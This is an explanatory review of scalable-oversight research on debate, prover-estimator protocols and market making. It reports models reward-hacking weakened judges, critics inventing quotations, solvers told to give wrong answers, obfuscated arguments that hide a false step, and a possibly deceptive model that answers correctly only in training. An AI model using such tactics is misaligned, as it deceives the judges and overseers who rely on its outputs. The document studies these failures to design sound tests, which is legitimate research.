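Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline then hacked the judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the standard judge with a critic alone. The reply did not help with the standard judge, whose verdicts had remained reliable without it.

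With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, while the solver's replies became more accusatory. Accuracy still held up well, so the solver's answers can remain good even when the debate about them is dishonest. That dishonesty would be a serious problem for anyone who also planned to rely on the criticisms.

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers and, in some runs, told the critic to mislead the judge into the wrong verdict. The solver's accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but peaked at a similar level. The solver learned to ignore the instruction, probably because it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. When the weakened judge also faced a misleading critic, the solver's accuracy still peaked at about the same level, though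 the judge's verdicts were worse.

This shows that training can override an instruction in a prompt. Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test, and they have not yet tested a model that has learned to be deceptive. Such a model might detect that the experiment rewards correct answers and give them only during training.

### Why other experiments came out differently

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic against a weaker judge on mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, so the judge's verdicts became less reliable.

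These two findings are compatible. Suppose the judge at first approves 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic has learned to discredit every solution, the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions. Developers may be able to tolerate this if they use only the solver after training, but they could not use the judge's verdicts to decide which solutions to trust.

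Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the starting point. The model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues believe that Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to leave room for improvement. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to reason well within that limit. Kenton and colleagues chose harder problems and a model that still had a lot to learn.

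Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated one with a nested form of best-of-n. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, then 50 criticisms of each solution, and in some versions 20 replies to each criticism. After reading the criticisms and any replies, a judge estimated the probability that each solution was correct. Selecting the criticisms that lower this probability simulates a trained critic, and selecting the solutions that still have the highest probability after those criticisms simulates a trained solver.

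Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 after three different criticisms, and gives a correct one 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. If the critic picks at random, the wrong solution has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.63. If the critic picks the most damaging criticism each time, the correct solution scores higher, 0.6 against 0.3, so the stronger critic changes which solution is selected.

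Arcadia Alignment tested this on 28 programming tasks, grid puzzles and formal proofs that the solver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often got wrong. When the judge saw only the solution, selecting harder for its approval on programming tasks raised approval but lowered accuracy. On grid puzzles, harder selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic removed the harmful effect on programming tasks. Allowing a reply raised accuracy further on programming tasks and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

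Selecting stronger criticisms made no clear difference overall. It helped on some programming tasks, when the better critic computed an input on which the program failed. On at least one other task, no critic could find such an input, and selecting for persuasive criticisms reduced accuracy. The estimates also became noisier with stronger selection, so Arcadia Alignment could not tell whether optimising the critic is useful or harmful on average.

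Its results suggest that a fixed critic may be enough, whereas Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than none. The difference may come from the kind of optimisation. Best-of-n chooses among solutions to one question at a time, so the solver cannot learn a trick on one question and repeat it on the next. Reinforcement learning can reward a trick that fools a fixed critic on every question, until the solver always uses it. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of its method, which also misses any tactic too rare to appear among the 50 samples.

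Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the hidden-story questions and assigned each debater an answer to defend. They had Llama 3 8B, a small language model, generate pairs of alternative speeches, and trained it to prefer the speech that the judge found more convincing. After this training, the judge was four percentage points more accurate on the model's debates. Training a consultant in the same way produced no such gain.

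The trained debater quoted almost twice as much text as before, so it had learned to give the judge more evidence. Rebuttals seemed to matter less, since the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when two advisers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Because one debater always had to defend the wrong answer, the experiment cannot show whether training would lead a model to choose correct answers.

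It also doesn't show that training on pairs of outputs avoids reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, 2024) reports that models trained this way also get worse under heavy optimisation, often before completing one pass through their training data.

| Experiment | Task | Optimisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Hidden stories, with assigned answers | Training on pairs of speeches | Judge more accurate |
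| Wells and colleagues | Mathematics the model could mostly solve already | Reinforcement learning | Solver more accurate, judge less reliable |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programs, puzzles and proofs, chosen for difficulty | Nested best-of-n | A critic generally helped, and optimising it had no clear effect |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics with room to improve | Reinforcement learning with word limits on the critic | Solver more accurate, judge reliable for longer |

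### Making a training run informative

Accuracy may never fall in a run simply because the optimisation pressure was too weak, so the experimenter needs a comparison run in which reward hacking does occur. Kenton and colleagues used the single-player baseline for this. If the baseline's accuracy had also kept rising, debate's steady accuracy would have been little evidence that a critic prevents reward hacking.

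In a game between two players, a steady win rate can also mislead. It may mean that both have stopped learning, that both are improving at the same speed, or that they are cycling through the same tactics, each dropping one once the other has learned to beat it. Matches between *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, can show which is happening. If later solvers beat an earlier critic more often than earlier solvers did, the solver is still improving.

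Kenton and colleagues paired solvers and critics from nearby checkpoints, up to 5% of the training run apart. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and the solver after about 40%, and the researchers saw no clear sign of cycles. This test could miss a cycle longer than 5% of the run. Arnesen and colleagues instead had every checkpoint debate every other. Their fully trained model won 67% of its debates, compared with 31% for the version before self-play.

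Accuracy on held-out questions shows whether the model has learned something general or only memorised its training questions. A high target score on those questions is much weaker evidence of this, because tricks for persuading the judge can also generalise. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than the answer-key reward did. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Reward hacking began sooner when they trained on only a fifth of the problems.

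A second judge not used in training can help detect these tricks. When Arnesen and colleagues had a different model judge the speeches, its verdicts on the debaters at various stages of training had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the original judge. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit quirks of the original judge.

Training also depends on chance, such as the order of the questions and the outputs the model happens to try. The model may find a way to fool the judge in one run but not in another, so the experimenter should repeat each condition with several random seeds and report every run. The average of three runs at 75%, 75% and 45% is 65%, which would hide that one run scored much lower than the others.

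Accuracy at the end of training matters as much as peak accuracy. Finding the peak requires an answer key, so developers who train with the target on questions without one must choose when to stop some other way. If accuracy rises to 75% and then drops to 50%, they may well end up with the 50% model. Fixing the length of the run in advance and reporting the final accuracy gives a fairer idea of the accuracy they would get.

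A run that passes all these checks tests the target only up to the optimisation pressure it applied. A false pass that occurs once in 10,000 outputs will rarely appear in a best-of-100 test, but will appear more often than not in a best-of-10,000 test. Reports should therefore give the number of draws or training steps, the target score the model reached, and the KL divergence. Developers who train for longer, or start from a model that is better at finding high-scoring outputs, will need to repeat the test at that higher pressure.

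## Testing whether an honest player can expose a false argument

Debate works only if an honest opponent can find the flaw in a false answer and make the judge see it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a dispute over a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that calls a library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version. The judge then has to check only the version, not the rest of the code.

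The reviewer succeeds because it knows where to look, like a debater who can quote the one line of a hidden story that settles the question. If every question in a test has such a short refutation, the result provides little evidence about questions that don't.

Exposing a flaw in an argument also doesn't prove that its answer is wrong. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, a judge who spotted a bad step might still have had to solve the problem to assess the final answer, which is much harder than spotting the step. They say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

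### An error that neither side can locate

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics problems under rules that made evasion difficult. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a wrong answer in which a few steps were false but neither debater knew which. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, perhaps from having a good argument for another answer, but could only say that each step had a small chance of being false.

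Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps and exactly one is false. Checking one random step finds the flaw 1% of the time, and checking ten finds it 10% of the time. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be flawed or sound, finding no flaw in ten checks should lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 47%.

Being fairly sure of each step in a long argument doesn't justify being sure of the whole argument. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be correct, the probability that they are all correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The probability can be lower if the steps aren't independent. For example, if exactly one of the 100 steps is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, each step is still 99% likely to be correct, but the argument certainly fails.

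Honest arguments can be as long as false ones. Barnes and Christiano show honest arguments that had around 30 steps with less than half written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single step, and they think requiring this is probably unreasonable. A dishonest debater can also claim that a sound argument has a hidden flaw, and the judge will find it hard to tell this from a case where the flaw is real.

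Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be hard to factor. An honest debater can prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. A liar who says it has no prime factors picks some number X and claims that there are none below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one would be able to factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is too hard for anyone to be expected to find the flaw. They are more worried about arguments that don't look suspicious.

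They report that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. But when a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "not systematically", so it is unclear how often another expert would have found the flaw.

### Judging one step at a time

An honest player may know what is wrong with an argument but be unable to show it. The research organisation Ought encountered this problem in a 2020 experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they thought was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. This opinion served as the answer key. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

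Participants saw one step without the rest of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the results depended heavily on how Ought combined the estimates:

| Rule for passing a step | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
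|---|---|---|
| Even the lowest estimates are above about 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |
| The 25th-percentile estimate is above 50% | 12 of 24 | 9 of 25 |

Ought chose the first rule after seeing the data, so new claims would probably give worse results.

Under the second rule, participants overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. One claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not explain the mistake as debaters who write their own arguments can.

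Some of the errors may have come from the answer key, since Ought thought three of the nine claims were not necessarily false. The procedure also rejected true claims when the evidence was indirect. For example, a reviewer may praise a film by describing its scenes over several paragraphs without ever saying it is good.

### What a proof can add

A proof can cover every possible opponent, whereas an experiment tests an honest player only against the opponents included in it. But a proof applies to a simplified model of debate, with assumptions about the judge and about what the players can compute. Irving and colleagues, for instance, assumed players with unlimited computing power, who can always find the one false step, so their proof doesn't address obfuscated arguments.

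Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a judge with limited attention. Two debaters know everything about the world, which the model represents as a list of features. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, and they take turns revealing features until the judge has seen a fixed number. The judge then forms an estimate $\hat f$ from those features. If the answers are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first debater receives

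$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

and the second receives the opposite amount. Each debater therefore does best by answering whatever the judge will end up believing, even if it is false.

Kovařík and Carey call a debate *truth promoting* if optimal play leads to the correct answer in every possible world. A weaker version requires only that the average error be small. For example, suppose the question is whether ten fair coins all show heads, and the judge can look at only four. If any coin shows tails, a debater can reveal it and prove that the answer is "no". If all ten show heads, the judge will still think "yes" has a probability of at most 1/64 after seeing four, so both debaters will answer close to 0 although the truth is 1. This happens in only one of 1,024 worlds, so the average error is small, but the debate is not truth promoting.

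If the question is instead whether the number of heads is even, the judge learns nothing about the answer from seeing four of the coins, so neither the true answer nor the false one has a short demonstration. Both debaters will give a probability of one half however the coins landed.

The model leaves out lies about individual features, on the grounds that the judge could check and punish them. It also assumes that the judge draws the right conclusion from the features it sees, which Ought's participants often failed to do with quotations.

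### Limiting how fragile an argument may be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither player can find the flaw in an argument, the prover cannot show that any particular probability is wrong, so the estimator wins.

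They prove two results about questions that players can split repeatedly, until human judgement can settle the pieces:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it has a stable argument and can solve the subproblems.
- **Soundness:** an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. This holds even if the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated.

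An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is unstable. If each step's probability drops from 100% to 99%, it becomes possible that some step is always false, so the conclusion can go from certainly true to certainly false. An honest prover with no stable argument will therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. For a computer program, they suggest that the prover offer many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test.

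The soundness result applies to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator finds the best response to it. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. The proposer splits the claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities set by the protocol, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. After $d$ rounds, the judge checks the remaining subclaim.

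Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would expose an error at least about 26% of the time. If the proposer says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error may reverse the conclusion, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time.

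The protocol measures this with a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ such that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that achieves this:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i.$$

A critic who picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$ has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking one the proposer got wrong. The value of $\rho$ is just under 4 with 66 supporting papers out of 99, and 100 for an argument that needs all of its 100 steps.

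If the sensitivity is at most $\rho$ in each of $d$ rounds, a proposer who defends a false claim loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, this bound is only 1 in 64, so a single debate may well miss the false claim. About 190 repetitions would catch it with 95% probability, whereas checking every final subclaim would take $99^3$ (about 970,000) checks.

This guarantee holds for each question separately, while the soundness of prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions. Honest play is also the best strategy for each player whatever the other does, and the critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. But everyone has to agree on how the subclaims combine, and the judge has to be right about the final subclaims. An honest proposer must also have an argument within the sensitivity limit and be able to solve its subproblems.

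Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use the judge only to answer questions. For the 100-step argument, any procedure that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 90 checks. Both protocols protect the judge by ruling out such arguments, and neither offers a quick way to find the flaw.

### From equilibrium to training

Training may not produce honest play, even if there is a proof that honest play wins. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about the stories in QuALITY. Stronger language models judged the final subclaims, and their verdicts provided the prover's reward and the labels for training the estimator to give accurate probabilities.

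The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The KL divergence between the prover and its starting point stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed the prover.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't reliably lead to behaviour that models can learn, and that the cause is structural, not just a matter of scale. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it put little optimisation pressure on the prover. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they did not test arguments with hidden flaws. They also found that the judges' verdicts were noisy, which alone could have prevented learning. They recommend first checking that the final verdicts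 are consistent, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both players together.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study the more basic difficulty that the players must learn what convinces the judge, seeing its verdicts but never the correct answers. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge always reaches the correct answer if the proposer uses the good argument, but the opponent's reply determines the verdict if the proposer uses the bad one.

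The proposer starts with a random choice and changes it only after losing. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If the opponent always agrees, the proposer then wins every round with that wrong answer. On average, it is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds, although its expected number of losses is at most 1.5 in total.

Such an agreeable opponent seems unlikely, but it counts as optimal if the players aim to minimise their worst-case losses. In the opponent's worst case, the proposer has the correct answer and the good argument, so the opponent loses every round whatever it does, and all of its strategies are equally good by this standard. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the opponent's avoidable losses. The best opponent then always disagrees, and the expected number of wrong answers drops to at most 1.5.

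A critic trained by reinforcement learning would probably still learn to disagree, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did, because disagreeing would win more often. The example is therefore a reason to check what an equilibrium proof assumes, but not a reason to expect critics to become agreeable.

Mistakes by the judge may matter more in practice. In another example, cooperating players make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play, if the judge is reliable, but they can make at least $1.5k$ mistakes if the judge errs in $k$ rounds on average. Lechner and colleagues also construct harder problems on which each error by the judge can cause many more mistakes. An experimenter could test this on real models by reversing a known share of verdicts during training and measuring how much the solver's error rate rises.

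### Including questions without a short refutation

A test of debate should include wrong answers that the honest player knows are wrong but cannot refute briefly. Barnes and Christiano describe a way to write such answers in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is about equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

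The player then defends each assertion in the same way. To defend A, the player chooses another uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Both assertions are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Each repetition doubles the number of assertions but leaves only one false, so seven levels produce one false assertion among 128.

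The experimenter has to know where the flaw is, so the uncertain statements should be ones that only the experimenter can settle. For example, the experimenter could multiply two large primes and ask whether the smaller prime has an even tens digit. The test also needs sound arguments in the same style, or the judge could learn to reject the style. The experimenter can make these by starting with a true F and a true A, which gives an argument of the same form in which every step is true.

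Before the debates, the experimenter should ask the honest player whether each conclusion is true and which step, if any, is false. If the player knows a conclusion is false but picks the false step no more often than chance, the argument is obfuscated for that player. The experimenter should also show the judge some of the false steps, each with a correct explanation of the error. If the judge still accepts a step, finding the flaw would not have been enough to convince the judge. The experimenter should report the results for these two kinds of argument in separate rows.

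The judge should be able to answer "cannot be decided". Suppose it hears 50 sound arguments and 50 flawed ones that nobody can tell apart:

| Verdict on all 100 arguments | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Accuracy if a coin toss settles undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Cannot be decided | 0 | 0 | 50% on average |

Accuracy is the same in all three cases, but the first judge accepts 50 flawed arguments and the second calls 50 sound ones wrong. The third makes neither mistake, and a developer would know to look for another way to settle the questions left undecided. A judge could avoid both mistakes by never deciding, so the report should also give the share of sound arguments that the judge accepts.

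If the players are trained, the reward for an undecided debate matters too. Suppose the proposer receives 1 for a win, 0.5 for an undecided debate and 0 for a loss. A proposer with a correct answer but a fragile argument might win 40% of its debates and lose the rest, for an average reward of 0.4. If an obfuscated argument for a false answer always leaves the debate undecided, the proposer gets 0.5, so training would favour the false answer. Giving the proposer nothing for an undecided debate removes this advantage, but a proposer with a correct answer then also gets nothing when the judge cannot decide.

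## Testing a prediction market as the target

Unlike a debate, which ends with a winner, a prediction market produces a price that people can read as a probability. If the payment rule is well designed, traders expect to profit most by moving the price to the probability they honestly believe is right. But they are predicting whatever the organisers will use to settle the market, and if nobody can check the answer to a question, the organisers can't settle it by the true answer.

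### How a scoring rule pays traders

Under the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson devised, people trade with a formula instead of with one another. The organisers sell "yes" shares, which pay 1 if an event happens, and "no" shares, which pay 1 if it doesn't. If traders have bought $q_1$ yes shares and $q_2$ no shares, each new buyer pays the amount by which the purchase increases

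$$C(q_1,q_2) = b\,\ln\!\left(e^{q_1/b} + e^{q_2/b}\right).$$

The price of a yes share is $e^{q_1/b}/(e^{q_1/b}+e^{q_2/b})$, and $b$ sets how many shares it takes to move it.

With $b = 1$ and no shares sold, the price is 0.5. A trader who buys 1.39 yes shares raises it to 0.8 and pays 0.92. If the event happens, the shares pay 1.39, so the trader gains 0.47. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 0.92 paid. In general, moving the price from $p$ to $r$ earns $\ln(r/p)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$ if it doesn't.

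A trader who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to gain 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 from this trade. The expected gain would be 0.17 if the trader stopped at 0.7 and 0.15 if the trader went on to 0.9.

### Settling the market on a judge's verdict

Suppose a claim is true, but the judge whose verdict settles the market rejects true claims of this kind 70% of the time. A trader who knows both facts expects to gain 0.08 by lowering the price from 0.5 to 0.3. Raising it to 0.9 because the claim is true would lose the trader 0.95 on average. Expected profit is highest at 0.3, so the market pushes traders to forecast the judge's verdict rather than the truth. Better-informed traders would bring the price closer to 0.3.

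Ordinary markets have the same dependence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) notes that their correctness depends on the integrity of the process that settles them. (Organisers can also settle a market on other participants' reports, which creates different problems.)

An experimenter should therefore compare prices separately with the judge's verdicts and with the answer key. If the price is on the same side of 0.5 as the verdict for 95 of 100 claims, and the verdict is right for 80, the price is right for between 75 and 85. Improving the traders' forecasts cannot raise the price's accuracy much further, so the experimenter has to improve the judge's verdicts, for example by giving the judge better arguments.

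### Market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training a model to predict what a judge would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. A model, M, predicts the probability that the judge will answer "yes" at the end.
2. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument intended to shift M's prediction as far as possible.
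3. M reads the argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing or the models reach a limit.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final estimate.
5. Training rewards each of M's predictions for being close to the judge's final estimate, and each of the adversary's arguments for how far it moved M's next prediction.

After training, developers keep M and discard the adversary. M's stable prediction serves as the answer.

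A trader in this market can influence the event being traded. If the price is 0.4 and the trader has an argument that would raise the judge's probability to 0.8, shares bought at 0.4 are worth 0.8 on average once the judge hears the argument. A stable price suggests that no trader has such an argument left.

The adversary earns a reward for moving M's prediction in either direction, so it can earn more by exposing its own lies. If a lie raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, revealing the lie might lower it to 0.2. Once M has learned that lies get exposed, it should stop reacting to them, and the adversary should stop telling them.

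For this to work, the adversary must be *myopic*, meaning it considers only the reward for its next argument. An adversary that planned ahead could tell the lie and then retract it, moving the prediction by 0.4 and then 0.7. Moving the prediction straight from 0.5 to 0.2 would change it by only 0.3.

A stable prediction can still be wrong. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every counterargument. A commenter added that the adversary's first argument might persuade the judge not to read the rest. The prediction would then be stable because nothing written afterwards could affect the judge.

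### Sums, circular arguments and coins

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that market making requires more of the judge than debate does. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two at a time. In a debate, players who disagree about the total can state the sum of each half, then argue about a half they disagree on. After ten such steps they reach a single number, which the judge can check. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the adversary would have to show over a thousand additions.

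Hubinger replied that arguments could cite M's own predictions. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument. The first is that the sum of a one-number list is that number. The second is that M predicts $x$ for the first half of a list and $y$ for the second, so the total is $x + y$.

For example, M might have to predict the sum of the list 3, 5, 2, 7. If M gives the wrong sum for the list containing only 3, the adversary earns a reward by pointing to the 3, so M learns the right sums for one-number lists. If M then gives 9 for the list 3, 5, the adversary can cite M's predictions of 3 and 5. Once M has learned that the halves sum to 8 and 9, the adversary can attack any total except 17 in the same way. By induction, the correct sum is the only prediction that the adversary cannot exploit, however long the list.

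Shah objected that the judge now has to trust predictions it cannot verify. This works for sums because every argument refers to shorter lists, but other arguments can be circular. The adversary might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that prediction by citing 8 − 5 = 2. Each step is valid algebra, so a judge who can check only the algebra would accept both. Shah thought this might not matter in practice, since there are usually many ways to argue for a true answer and they are unlikely to fail consistently. He said he would like to see experiments.

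Another commenter pointed out that M will make mistakes while it is learning. If M gets 1% of single numbers wrong, and those errors are independent and carry into larger sums, about 47% of its sums for 64 numbers will be wrong. Even when M gives the correct total for a list, an argument that cites M's wrong sum for half of the list may lead the judge to a different total, in which case training will penalise M for a correct answer.

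Shah's coin example shows how an adversary can earn reward by withholding information. Suppose 520 of 1,000 coins landed heads, and M and the adversary can see all of them. The judge sees one coin per argument and estimates the total as the heads seen so far plus half the remaining coins. If the adversary reveals ten random coins, the judge's final estimate will be about 500, so M's most accurate prediction is also about 500. Each revealed coin moves the prediction by about half a head, which earns the adversary a reward. If M predicted the true count from the start and never changed its prediction, the adversary would earn nothing.

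Hubinger answered that this adversary is not myopic in the sense he intended, because it considers how its habits affected M's earlier predictions. When Shah asked how developers could train the right kind of adversary, Hubinger suggested inspecting models' internal workings with tools, but said that nobody yet knew whether this would work. Even the right kind of adversary would not fix this example, because the judge's estimate would reach only 505 if all ten coins shown were heads.

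*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a related problem with paying for information by its immediate effect. For example, an event might have a probability of 10%, which one fact raises to 40% and a second fact then lowers to 20%. Under the logarithmic score, a buyer who hears only the first fact will value it at about 0.31, while a buyer who hears both will value them together at about 0.04. The seller therefore earns more by withholding the second fact.

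They propose judging each contribution at the end, after everyone has had a chance to add more, which generalises market making to questions that aren't yes-or-no. Someone else could then profit by supplying the second fact. But they show that a true claim may still lose if defending it costs too much. Suppose the claim would lead to a decision worth 1 more than the alternative, refuting it costs little, and answering the refutation costs 100. Nobody will then make the claim, so the judge will choose the worse option.

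### An experiment without training

Holmes showed early on, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, that language models can play both roles, but did not include the training steps or measure how well the method works. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the procedure with 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers. The sets covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and moral judgement (Scruples and two parts of ETHICS).

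The same model played both the market maker and the trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a number from 0 to 1. The trader then wrote one sentence to raise or lower that number as much as possible. This continued until the market maker had answered ten times or its last three numbers lay within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of its first and last answers.

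| Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

(The GPT figure for the justice questions is the average of the five models' results. The published average is −1.0, which matches those results only if GPT-4.1-nano, the one GPT model that improved, is left out.)

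The results vary widely around the averages. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, while the largest Qwen model gained 0.4. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three Llama models gained an average of 1. Among the GPT and Llama models, scores fell in 20 of the 45 results.

Even the gains are weak evidence about market making as an optimisation target, because Gho and colleagues trained neither player. The market maker therefore could not learn which arguments to distrust, nor the trader which falsehoods would persuade it. The researchers also instructed the trader not to make anything up, and they acknowledge that they assumed good faith. There was no separate judge and the market maker stated its own opinion, so the experiment did not test whether a model can predict someone else's final view.

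The choice of baseline also leaves the cause of the gains unclear. A model that answers several times may improve because it has more opportunity to reason, though Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found that three rounds of self-revision lowered a Llama model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 76.4% to 67.2%. One fair baseline would give each model the same number of attempts with no trader. Another would give it arguments that weren't chosen to move the price. Gho and colleagues say that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they don't publish the results behind this comparison.

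The rule for deciding when a price has settled is also loose. The sequence 0.42, 0.51, 0.60 counts as settled, although it is rising steadily and has crossed from "no" to "yes". The rule needs only three answers, so the process can stop after two arguments.

### A stronger test of market making

A better experiment would use questions that have an answer key and a separate judge who never sees it. The experimenter would train M to predict the judge's final view and train the adversary to move M's predictions, then freeze M and train a new adversary against it. If the new adversary can still move predictions that had settled, M was stable only against the arguments used in its training.

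The experimenter should run each question from several starting prices, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In market making, this means giving M a first prediction it did not choose. If a question settles at 0.2 from a low start and 0.8 from a high one, the settled price reflects the starting point and not just the arguments. The same can happen when people trade. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly changed the prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days.

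Accuracy should be reported separately for settled and unsettled prices. Suppose two methods each settle on 160 of 200 questions, and each gets 80% of all 200 right:

| | Settled prices correct | Unsettled prices correct |
|---|---|---|
| First method | 144 of 160 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Second method | 128 of 160 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

A developer using the first method could act on settled prices and send the other questions elsewhere. Under the second method, a settled price is no more trustworthy than an unsettled one. The 16 settled errors under the first method are the most important cases to examine. For each, the experimenter should check whether M accurately predicted a wrong answer from the judge or predicted the judge badly.

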